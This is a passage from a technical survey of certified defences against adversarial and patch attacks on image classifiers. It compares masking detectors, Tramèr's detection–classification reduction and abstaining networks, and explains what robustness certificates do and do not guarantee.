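McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, introduced detection by masking, with a slightly different rule. To defend a CIFAR-10 image against a 5 × 5 patch, they slide a 7 × 7 mask across it one pixel at a time, producing 26 × 26 = 676 masked versions. Nine of these hide the patch completely, and they form a 3 × 3 block in the grid of predictions. For each 3 × 3 block, the defence averages the confidence in each label after dropping the lowest of the nine values, so that one bad prediction does not distort the average. If the average for a label is at least τ, the block votes for that label; otherwise it casts no vote.

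The defence compares masked predictions with each other, rather than with the prediction for the whole image, and warns if two blocks vote for different labels. An image is certified if every block votes for the true label. Wherever the attacker places the patch, one block is unaffected and still votes for the true label, so any vote for another label causes a warning.

McCoyd and colleagues count a clean image as correct only if it has the right label and triggers no warning. At a high threshold, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.4%, almost the same as the underlying network's 92.5%, but certified accuracy was only 43.8%. Lowering the threshold raised certified accuracy by 18.3 points, to 62.1%, and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points, to 90.6%. Lowering it further raised certified accuracy by another 15.5 points, to 77.6%, but reduced clean accuracy by 11.8 points, to 78.8%. These losses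 in clean accuracy are false alarms, because a lower threshold adds votes, which can turn agreement into disagreement but cannot replace one agreed label with another.

The method also depends on training the network with masked images. Without this training, McCoyd and colleagues found the defence extremely ineffective.

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses the comparison with the whole image described above, but places the masks inside the network. The network first computes a grid of features, each depending on only a small square of the image. A patch can therefore alter only a limited block of features, and the defence hides each possible block in turn. The mask must be (p + r − 1)/s features wide, rounded up, where the patch is p pixels wide, each feature depends on r × r pixels, and neighbouring features are s pixels apart. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the mask is 8 features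 wide. The early layers, which require a lot of computation, run only once, so on CIFAR-10 the method takes about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports.

The published pseudocode is slightly inconsistent. It warns only if the confidence is above τ, but it certifies an image whose confidence equals τ exactly. The written explanation corrects this by requiring confidence above τ for certification.

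Xiang and Mittal's results show the trade-off at several thresholds, for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. A false alarm again counts as an error in clean accuracy:

| τ | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 28.0% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 62.7% | 32.0% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.6 | 62.1% | 35.5% | 80.2% | 74.3% |
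| 0.5 | 60.9% | 39.0% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| 0.3 | 56.1% | 45.4% | not reported | not reported |

Xiang and Mittal observe that certified accuracy rises much faster than clean accuracy falls. This is true on ImageNet down to τ = 0.5, where certified accuracy has risen by 11 points and clean accuracy has fallen by 2. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.3 adds only 6.4 points of certified accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by another 4.8. On CIFAR-10, the gain and loss are close over the whole range, with certified accuracy rising by 7.4 points and clean accuracy falling by 6.8.

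At τ = 0.3, the share of ImageNet images that PatchGuard++ certifies is 19.4 points higher than for an earlier recovery defence with similar clean accuracy. A better recovery method can remove this advantage. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that masks the image twice and certifies recovery if the network gives the true label under every pair of masks. When such an image is attacked and the first mask hides the patch, the network gives the true label for every second mask. If the first mask misses the patch, at least one second mask hides it and gives the true label, so any label the network gives for every second mask must be the true one.

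The same paper compares this method with Minority Reports on ImageNet, using the same masks and a 2% patch. Minority Reports had the highest certified accuracy, 74.3%, but at a clean accuracy of around 84%, both methods had a certified accuracy of about 60%. Detection had higher certified accuracy only at settings with more false alarms. This comparison does not settle the theoretical question of whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image.

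### Two ways to count an image that triggers a warning

In both Minority Reports and PatchGuard++, a correctly labelled image that earns a certificate does not trigger a warning while it is unaltered, because all its relevant predictions agree. Other rules can certify an image that triggers a warning even before anyone attacks it. Such an image satisfies the definition of certified detection as long as every harmful patched version of it also triggers a warning. According to Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, some papers leave these images out of certified accuracy and others include them. The two scores need different names:

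- Strict certified accuracy is the share of test images that receive the correct label, trigger no warning while clean and have a certificate.
- Inclusive certified accuracy is the share that receive the correct label and have a certificate, with or without a warning.

Strict and inclusive certified accuracy can be far apart. A detector that warns about every input has a strict certified accuracy of zero, because no clean image passes without a warning. But no attack gets past it either, so every image has a valid certificate, and its inclusive certified accuracy equals the clean accuracy of the underlying network. If the network labels 82.5% of clean images correctly, the inclusive score is 82.5%, the highest that any detector built on that network can reach.

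Clean accuracy has the same ambiguity. McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal count a false alarm as an error, so their clean accuracy changes with the threshold. Zhou and colleagues (2025) ignore warnings and use the accuracy of the underlying network, which the threshold doesn't affect. Under this convention, the detector that always warns looks perfect, because its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

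Certificates are still useful for images that trigger warnings. Suppose a classifier mistakes a cliff sign for one that lifts the speed limit, and the detector catches the mistake. Without a certificate, an attacker could add a patch that stops the warning but keeps the wrong label. Inclusive certified accuracy measures this kind of protection for correctly labelled images, but it doesn't measure how many of those images the system can use.

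### Three later designs

Sliding a mask one pixel at a time becomes impractical on large images. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *ScaleCert* that Minority Reports would need 36,481 masked versions of one ImageNet image for a 2% patch, which take about 49 seconds on a graphics processor. ScaleCert keeps only the strongest signals in an early layer of the network, typically the top 10% to 20%, and sets the others to zero. Masks over parts of the image that do not feed these signals leave the prediction unchanged, so the defence can skip them, leaving fewer than 100 masked versions. ScaleCert certifies an image if the network gives all of these versions the true label, and it uses no confidence threshold.

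Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, ScaleCert reached 58.5% clean and 55.4% certified accuracy. In the same comparison, PatchGuard++ had higher clean accuracy (61.6%) but much lower certified accuracy (33.9%). The small gap between ScaleCert's two scores does not include the accuracy it lost to false alarms. In the version for 1% patches, the network alone labelled 75.0% of images correctly, but clean accuracy with the detector was 62.8%, so the detector issued warnings on about one in six of the images that the network had labelled correctly. Zhou and colleagues (2025) also regard ScaleCert's guarantee as weaker than those of other masking defences, because an attacker may be able to break its strategy for choosing where to mask.

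CrossCert combines two recovery defences. One is a modified PatchCleanser, which supplies the label, and the other votes over partial views of the image, as Salman and colleagues' method does. CrossCert warns if their labels differ, or if the modified PatchCleanser cannot reach a label by agreement. A single patch can cause an error without a warning only if it pushes both defences to the same wrong label. CrossCert certifies detection for an image if no patch position allows this.

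For some images, CrossCert also guarantees that no patch can trigger a warning, which Zhou and colleagues (2024) call unwavering certification. Ordinary detection certificates leave an attacker free to set off warnings on purpose. An unwavering certificate requires both recovery defences to certify the image and to agree on its label. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the results were:

| Guarantee for a correctly labelled image | Share of test images |
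|---|---|
| The patch causes no undetected change of label | 63.15% |
| The patch causes no change of label | 57.83% |
| The patch causes neither a change of label nor a warning | 39.52% |

CrossCert's detection score includes every image that PatchCleanser certifies, even if the voting defence disagrees about the clean image and causes a false alarm. Two simpler masking detectors, PatchCensor and ViP, scored 66.21% and 73.98% in the same tests. ViP scored highest of the three partly because its network, a masked autoencoder, had learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

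HiCert, a defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed in December 2025, goes furthest in certifying images that trigger warnings. Earlier masking detectors cannot certify an image if even one masked version receives the wrong label. HiCert can, as long as every wrong masked prediction has a confidence below the threshold τ. In use, it warns if any masked version receives a different label from the unmasked image, or receives the same label with a confidence below τ.

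The proof again relies on the mask that covers the patch. With that mask applied, the network gives the same output for the attacked image as for the clean one. If that output is the true label, it differs from the wrong label the attacker wants for the whole image, so HiCert warns. If the output is a wrong label, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ, and this low confidence triggers the warning even if the attacker makes the whole image receive the same wrong label.

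Raising HiCert's threshold therefore makes certificates easier to obtain and warnings more frequent, whereas raising the threshold in PatchGuard++ has the opposite effect. At τ = 0, both rules reduce to plain masking, which warns about any disagreement. At τ = 1, HiCert warns about every input and certifies every image.

Zhou and colleagues tested the three rules on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a masked autoencoder, the same 36 masks and a 2% patch. They also break the results down by whether each image was correctly labelled, certified and flagged with a warning. Adding up the relevant groups gives both versions of certified accuracy and the false alarm rate over all clean images:

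| Rule | τ | Strict certified accuracy | Inclusive certified accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 0.8 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 1% |
| PatchGuard++ | 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 8% |
| Plain masking | 0 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 24% |
| HiCert | 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 35% |
| HiCert | 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 57% |
| HiCert | 0.9 | 13.7% | 82.4% | 86% |
| Always warns | 1 | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |

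HiCert at τ = 0.8 beats plain masking by 12.7 points on the inclusive score, coming within half a point of the maximum, but trails plain masking by 26.9 points on the strict score. Its strict score equals that of PatchGuard++ at the same threshold, because both methods certify a correctly labelled image without raising a warning only if every masked version gets the true label with confidence of about τ or more. All of HiCert's gain in certified accuracy therefore comes from images that trigger a warning even when clean.

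Zhou and colleagues do not hide this cost. They report four further measures, which give a fuller description of the detector than certified accuracy alone:

| Measure | What it counts | Plain masking | HiCert, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ratio | certified images among all test images, whether correctly labelled or not | 69.3% | 93.8% |
| Silent accuracy | correct labels among clean images that trigger no warning | 91.3% | 97.5% |
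| False silent ratio | mislabelled clean images that trigger no warning | 37.9% | 6.1% |
| False alert ratio | correctly labelled clean images that trigger a warning | 16.0% | 48.6% |

A label that passes HiCert without a warning is much more reliable than one that passes plain masking, but HiCert warns about nearly half of the correctly labelled images. Zhou and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worth accepting in safety-critical systems, and their attack tests give some evidence that the warnings provide real protection. They attacked 500 ImageNet images at three patch sizes, with up to 80 random starts and 150 steps per start. At every size, an attack got past plain masking on more than a quarter of the images, but past HiCert on fewer than a fifth. With the smallest patch, almost every image that plain masking could not certify proved vulnerable, so plain masking's low certified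 accuracy on ImageNet mainly reflects real vulnerability rather than a loose proof. The attack used the gradients of the underlying network but no knowledge of the defence, so an attacker who knew the defence might succeed more often.

The gain also depends on the network. With an ordinary vision transformer, HiCert at τ = 0.8 raised inclusive certified accuracy only from 64.9% to 70.1%. Even with the masked autoencoder at τ = 0.9, some images cannot be certified because the mask changes what the picture shows. When the mask hid the dial of a combination lock, the network labelled it "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. A photograph labelled "flagpole" also contained a church, and with the flag hidden, the network classified the image as a church with a confidence of 0.96.

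### Comparing thresholds with a ROC curve

Researchers usually compare detectors across all thresholds with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of attacked inputs that trigger a warning against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A detector that never warns is at 0% on both axes, and one that always warns is at 100% on both. Random warnings fall on the diagonal between these points, and a useful detector lies above it. A detection rate published without its false alarm rate does not show whether a detector is useful, because any detector can reach 100% detection by always warning.

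For certified detectors, plotting certified accuracy against the false alarm rate makes more sense than drawing an ordinary ROC curve. Zhou and colleagues draw a similar plot of the certified ratio against the false alert ratio. An ordinary ROC curve needs a sample of attacks, and a stronger attack can lower it, just as new attacks lowered the scores of earlier defences. It also counts an undetected patch as a miss even when the patch fails to change the label, although certified detection does not require a warning in that case.

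The choice of score also matters when comparing the three rules above. Inclusive certified accuracy rises to 82.5% as the false alarm rate approaches 100%. Near the end of that rise, moving HiCert from τ = 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.4 points of certified accuracy but nearly 30 points to the false alarm rate. Strict certified accuracy instead peaks at 69.3%, the score of plain masking, and then falls to zero. PatchGuard++ is the better choice for a system that can tolerate false alarms on only 8% of inputs, even though its certified accuracy at that setting is lower than that of plain masking.

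### When attacks are rare

Most warnings can be false even when the false alarm rate is low, because nearly all inputs are clean. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 carries an attack, and the detector catches every attack but also warns about 2% of clean inputs. Among a million inputs, 100 carry an attack and all trigger warnings. The other 999,900 inputs produce 19,998 false alarms. Only 100 of the 20,098 warnings, about 0.5%, are real.

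In general, the share of warnings that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of inputs that carry an attack, d the share of attacks that trigger a warning and f the false alarm rate. With p = 1/10,000 and d = 1, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half of the warnings were real.

None of the rules tested on ImageNet comes close to that. If their false alarm rates held in use and they caught every attack, plain masking would produce about 2,400 false alarms for each real attack detected, and HiCert at τ = 0.8 about 5,700. PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.8 would produce about 80, but assuming it catches every attack is generous, since it certifies only 42.4% of the images. At τ = 0.9 it would produce about 20, and it certifies 13.7%.

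How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a warning. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could return control to the driver. With a false alarm rate of 2%, a car that classifies 200 signs on a journey would hand back control about four times without any attack. The same rate may be easy to manage at a checkpoint where a person inspects whatever the system flags. Zhou and colleagues suggest photographing an object several times before deciding, but this helps only if the detector does not make the same error on every photograph.

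Some of these warnings are useful even without an attack, because they flag images that the network mislabelled. Such images make up about 29% of the clean images that HiCert flags at τ = 0.8. For plain masking the share is about 45%, although plain masking flags fewer mislabelled images in total.

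## Whether rejecting an attacked input is easier than classifying it

Detectors often have higher reported scores than classifiers at the same budget, but rejecting an attacked input is in principle easier than labelling it correctly only by a factor of two in the budget. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands changes of size ε is as hard to achieve as a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2.

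The proof needs a score that applies to both. Robust accuracy with detection at budget ε is the share of test inputs that meet two conditions:

1. The detector accepts the unaltered input and labels it correctly.
2. For every altered version within ε, the detector either gives the correct label or rejects the input.

A false alarm violates the first condition. For a classifier that never rejects, the score equals ordinary robust accuracy. If a proof establishes the second condition, the score is the strict certified accuracy from the previous section.

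### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector meets both conditions at ε for an image x with true label y. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that treats any received input z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

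This classifier labels x correctly under every change up to ε/2. Let z be an altered version of x at a distance of at most ε/2. The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. It also cannot find a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, any point w in the search area satisfies

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

and within ε of x the detector either answers y or rejects.

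For an example with numbers, take inputs that are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10:

| Position of the input | Detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | cat | cat |
| from 2 to just under 5 | rejects | cat |
| from 5 to just under 8 | rejects | dog |
| 8 and above | dog | dog |

The detector is robust at ε = 6, since a cat moved by 6 never reaches the dog region at 8 and a dog moved by 6 never reaches the cat region below 2. If an attacker moves a cat to 3, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 6, where the only accepted points are cats, and returns "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5.5, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2.5 to 8.5, where the only accepted points are dogs, and wrongly returns "dog".

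Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction builds a detector from a classifier that labels x correctly under every change up to ε/2. The detector accepts an input z if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of z, and rejects it otherwise. It therefore accepts the unaltered x and labels it correctly.

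Now suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε, to a point z that the detector accepts with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z, including the point m halfway between x and z. But m is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier gives every point the correct label, so this is a contradiction.

On the line, this construction recovers the table's detector column from its classifier column. When a cat is moved to 6, the halfway point is 3, where the classifier still outputs "cat". Points near 6 therefore have different labels, so the detector rejects the input.

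The first construction keeps or improves the detector's accuracy on clean inputs. The second lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, because the detector also rejects clean inputs near a boundary. For example, the detector would reject a clean cat at 2.5, although the classifier labels it correctly.

Tramèr states both theorems for any measure of distance, but the second proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. The proof fails if distance is the number of changed pixels, because no image lies halfway between two images that differ in a single pixel.

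Tramèr acknowledges that neither theorem covers the patch attacks of the previous section. Adding patches in opposite corners, one after the other, makes two permitted changes, but the combined change is not a single patch, so patch size does not obey the triangle inequality. The masking defences still show a loose parallel, using single masks for detection but pairs of masks for recovery.

### Testing claims against the reduction

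The constructed classifier is usually impossible to run, because it would have to search far too many permitted changes. The equivalence therefore concerns what is possible in principle. It also carries limits on classifiers over to detectors. If no classifier can exceed some robust accuracy at ε, no detector can exceed it at 2ε. (Tramèr prints ε/2 in this place, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

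Nobody can run the classifier, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but does far worse on test images. If extra computation does not help much, a detector whose score implies a record-breaking classifier deserves the same suspicion as a direct claim to have built one. Tramèr concedes that it is an open question whether computation could help.

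To apply this test, Tramèr collected 14 published detectors without certificates. Most papers gave error rates rather than robust accuracy with detection, so he used a lower limit:

score ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + clean error)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false alarm rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and mislabelled 5% of clean images, so its claimed score was at least 56%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. Six of the 14, listed by first author, show the range:

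| Detector | Test | Claimed score at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Lee, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha, 2019 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Only the last two passed. Raghuram also claimed at least 74% for the detector on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that budget an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

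The scores were inflated mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Adaptive attacks later broke many of these defences. The reduction does not refute any of them, and because classifiers have improved since 2022, it now means little that a claim implied slightly higher robust accuracy than classifiers had then. But some of the claims are still implausible. Lee's claim implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best classifier on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71% at the easier budget of 8/255.

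### Certified detectors

Tramèr considers the reduction less informative for certified defences, because extra computation clearly helps produce certificates. With unlimited time, an adversarially trained network could be certified by trying every permitted change to each input. An inefficient classifier with certified accuracy far above the record would therefore not be surprising.

The certified scores Tramèr compared nevertheless fit the prediction closely. A classifier with 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 4/255 implies an inefficient detector with 39% at 8/255. The existing detector from *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) reached 37% by his count, or 36.4% by the error rate in the paper's abstract. With both budgets doubled, to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the classifier scored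 33% and the detector 32%.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues add an "abstain" class to the network's ordinary classes. An image is safe against a wrong label k if, for every change within the budget,

max(s_y − s_k, s_a − s_k) ≥ 0

where s_y, s_a and s_k are the scores of the true label, the abstain class and the wrong label. For example, if a change to a photograph of a cat produces scores of 2.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 3.0 for "abstain", the network rejects the image and the attack fails. The training loss has three parts:

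training loss = L_robust + λ₁ × L_abstain + λ₂ × L_clean

The first is the worst-case loss when only the true label counts as correct. The second is the worst-case loss when "abstain" is also acceptable, and the third is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between clean and certified accuracy. As in other certified training, interval bound propagation is used to compute the worst-case bounds.

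*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extended this design to several abstain classes. In its example, genuine inputs cluster around 0 on a line, and attacks cluster around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layers and one abstain class can reject attacks on only one side, and its error rate is about 34%. Adding a second abstain class lowers the error rate to below 10%. In larger networks, the abstain classes tend to end up rejecting the same attacks, so training penalises leaving any of them unused.

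Their CIFAR-10 results, converted from error rates, are:

| Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | classifier, interval bounds | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| 8/255 | one abstain class | 44.40% | 36.37% |
| 8/255 | several abstain classes | 43.28% | 42.45% |
| 16/255 | classifier, interval bounds | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| 16/255 | one abstain class | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| 16/255 | several abstain classes | 33.75% | 37.19% |

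The last row cannot be robust accuracy with detection, because that measure never exceeds clean accuracy. Baharlouei and colleagues count an image as verified if the network either labels it correctly or abstains, even if it would reject the unaltered image. By that rule, a network that always abstains would score 100%. They describe the test for one abstain class in the same way, so the 37% in Tramèr's comparison may also be too high. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), research on abstention usually guards against this problem by judging both the quality of the predictions and the share of inputs that receive one.

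Certified classifiers are a better standard of comparison because certificates can make Tramèr's second construction practical. The detector runs the certification method on each input and accepts only if the label is certified within ε/2. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) had already proposed using certificates to detect attacks, though this would also flag some harmless inputs. Tramèr warns that a loose method rejects more inputs than the ideal construction. However, the detector accepts every image that counts towards certified accuracy at ε/2, since each has a certificate, and the halfway argument shows that these images are protected up to ε. A classifier's certified accuracy at one budget is therefore a guaranteed score for a detector at twice that budget, and the detector is as fast as the certification method.

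SortNet, the Lipschitz-bounded classifier with 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, thus yields a detector with 40.39% at 16/255. This is higher than either abstaining network scores at that budget, even though their scores are counted more leniently. At 8/255, SortNet outscores the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues without rejecting anything. The network with several abstain classes scores higher there, at 42.45%, but an unknown part of that score may come from clean images it rejects. Using SortNet as a detector would lower its clean accuracy from 54.84% to 40.39%.

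*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) presents a newer abstaining classifier with a different kind of guarantee. With at least a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains on an altered training image or the change was larger than a calculated limit. Because this guarantee concerns training images and relies on a statistical model of the distances between classes, it gives no certified accuracy on test images to compare with Tramèr's prediction.

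### Extra information and the cost of rejection

The factor of two applies when the defender fixes the model before seeing any test inputs. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, let the defender train on the unlabelled test inputs, including those already attacked, and reject any input within ε/3 of a boundary, where ε is the attack budget. They show that if the classes are far enough apart for this training to withstand a given budget without rejection, adding rejection can triple that budget. But their procedure may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. Both figures come from attacks and neither is certified. The leading RobustBench classifier has since reached almost the same score without rejection or access to test inputs, though with far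 more training data.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to the score because it doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting inputs with even the tiniest change. One MNIST detector rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.50% under ℓ∞ attacks of size up to 0.4. But for 99.30% of test images, some change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject the image.

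Chen and colleagues therefore require correct labels for all changes up to a fraction α of the budget and allow rejection only beyond that. At α = 0 this is robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy. They build the detector from a two-class classifier by rejecting every input within δε of the boundary. An image altered by αε must still be more than δε from the boundary, or the detector would reject it. A wrong label that the detector accepts must lie more than δε beyond the boundary, so an attacker with budget ε must reach the boundary within (1 − δ)ε. The original classifier therefore has to be robust at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. The best choice of δ makes these equal and gives

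required classifier budget = (1 + α)ε/2

At α = 0, this gives Tramèr's factor of two. If a detector with a budget of 8/255 must label all changes up to 2/255 correctly, then α = 0.25 and the classifier has to be robust at 5/255, rather than the 4/255 required at α = 0. Chen and colleagues prove that their bound is tight in the worst case, so the advantage of rejection shrinks steadily as α rises and disappears at α = 1.

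## Why a certified prediction can still be wrong

All the certificates for classifiers described so far prove that a label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. Someone who relies on a prediction usually wants three properties:

- Stability: no change within a stated limit alters the label.
- Correctness: the label is the true one.
- Integrity: nobody has tampered with the input.

A certificate proves only stability. For an example, take inputs that are points on a line, and a classifier that labels everything below 6 "cat" and everything else "dog". The certified radius is the distance to 6. The system requires a certificate at a budget of 2:

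| Input received | Label | Radius | Certified at 2? | Correct? | Untampered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat at 1 | cat | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| dog at 3 | cat | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| cat moved from 1 to 2 | cat | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| cat moved from 5 to 7 | dog | 1 | no | no | no |
| cat moved from 5 to 11 | dog | 5 | yes | no | no |

Four of the five inputs have certificates at the required budget, and two of those four have the wrong label. The dog at 3 is an ordinary mistake that no attacker caused. The cat at 11 comes from an attacker who exceeded the budget.

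Certified accuracy measures correctness as well as stability, which is possible only because researchers know the labels of the test images. A system in use doesn't have labels for the images it classifies. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), which deals with attackers who corrupt training data, notes that a learner usually cannot be sure its prediction is right. Known certification methods therefore certify both right and wrong predictions.

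*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes certified accuracy from certification at inference time. Developers measure certified accuracy on labelled test data. With certification at inference time, the system checks each new input and can reject it or pass it to a person if the check fails.

At inference time, the share of certified predictions that are correct is more relevant than certified accuracy. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls this share conditional certified accuracy. Of the five images used earlier to define certified accuracy, A, B and D have certificates at a budget of 0.5, but the classifier mislabels D. Certified accuracy is therefore two out of five, or 40%, while conditional certified accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. At a budget of 1, only D has a certificate, so conditional certified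 accuracy is zero.

A conditional score can also be high when few inputs receive a certificate. The regression paper tested systems that predict an angle, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 10° of the true value. All the methods had conditional scores near 100%, but at the largest radius tested, the paper's own method certified about 5% of the data and the others almost none.

### The argument that certificates cannot identify attacks

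Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Part of their case is what they call the paradox of "detection without distinction". The argument has four steps:

1. A certificate describes the neighbourhood of the input that the system receives.
2. The system never sees the original input, so it cannot check whether anyone has altered the one it received.
3. An altered input can lie in a neighbourhood where the label is constant, just as an unaltered one can.
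4. A certificate therefore cannot distinguish an attacked input from a clean one.

One illustration is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, with a fixed expected value of 0.75. If that value is a vote share in randomized smoothing, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ, at every point. Photographs, attacked photographs and random noise all receive the same label and the same certificate.

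This classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%, because it always gives the same answer and the test set has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes. But a user who sees only the certificates would have no sign that anything was wrong. Cullen and colleagues worry that such a user will hear that robustness is "guaranteed" and take the prediction to be safe.

The first three steps are correct, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what "attacked" means. The conclusion holds if the word covers any input that someone has altered, as the harmless move from 1 to 2 in the table shows. It is false if the word covers only inputs that an attacker has altered within the budget so as to change the label.

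### What a certificate does rule out

Mangal and colleagues had proved the relevant theorem two years earlier. Let x₀ be the original input, x the version the system receives, and f the classifier. Suppose that the attacker keeps to the budget ε and that the system has certified x at ε:

1. Because the attacker kept to the budget, ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.
2. Because of the certificate, every point within ε of x has the label f(x).
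3. The original x₀ is one of those points, so f(x₀) = f(x).

If there was an attack, it did not change the prediction. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the original input x₀, or whether an attack took place, because the certificate covers every original from which x could have come. The proof assumes only that the certificate is sound and that distance is the same in both directions. It therefore also works for adversarial patches, since restoring the original pixels changes only the patch. Rounding errors can make a certificate unsound, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) explains, and so can faulty code, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) shows for one earlier program.

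It follows that an altered input whose label differs from the original's can carry only a certificate smaller than the alteration. Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances the limit is tighter still. If x and x₀ have different labels, their certified regions cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two labels. Hence

R(x) + R(x₀) ≤ ‖x − x₀‖

where R is the certified radius. In the table, the cat moved from 5 to 7 started with a radius of 1 and ended with a radius of 1, which together equal the distance it moved. The better protected the original was, the smaller the certificate on the altered version must be.

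The constant classifier is consistent with the theorem because nobody can change its label, so every mistake it makes was there before any attack. Cullen and colleagues concede the point for attackers who keep to the budget, but add that expecting smaller certificates on altered inputs is only a heuristic. That is true when comparing inputs in general, because an altered image can easily have a larger certified radius than some unaltered photograph, or even than its own original. But when an attacker has changed an input's label, the radius at the altered input provably cannot exceed the size of the alteration. Using this limit requires an upper bound on that size, which the defender can only assume.

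An input that passes the check can therefore still be misclassified for two reasons. The attacker may have exceeded the assumed budget, or the classifier may have mislabelled the original. The certificate does not show whether the original label was correct, however large the radius. A mislabelled image far from any boundary can have a larger certified radius than a correctly labelled one near a boundary.

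Attackers within the budget can also make certified predictions less reliable on average without changing any certified label. Suppose that among 100 inputs, 60 are correctly labelled and certified, 5 are certified with the wrong label, and 35 have no certificate. Conditional certified accuracy, the share of certified predictions that are correct, is 60 out of 65, or 92%. If an attacker moves 40 of the correct inputs close enough to a decision boundary to lose their certificates, 20 correct and 5 wrong certified predictions remain, and the share falls to 80%. Mangal and colleagues note that an input that fails the certification check has no guarantee, and that an attacker can exploit this to make the system less useful.

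A larger certificate on the original image prevents an attacker from pushing it into rejection. If no change of up to 2ε alters an image's label, every version within ε of it is still stable at ε. When the certificate comes from a Lipschitz bound, the computed radius shrinks by at most the distance moved, so an image certified at 2ε is still certified at ε after any change of up to ε. The share of inputs that an attacker cannot push into rejection is then at least the share certified at 2ε, which is usually much lower than the share certified at ε.

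### Alterations larger than the budget

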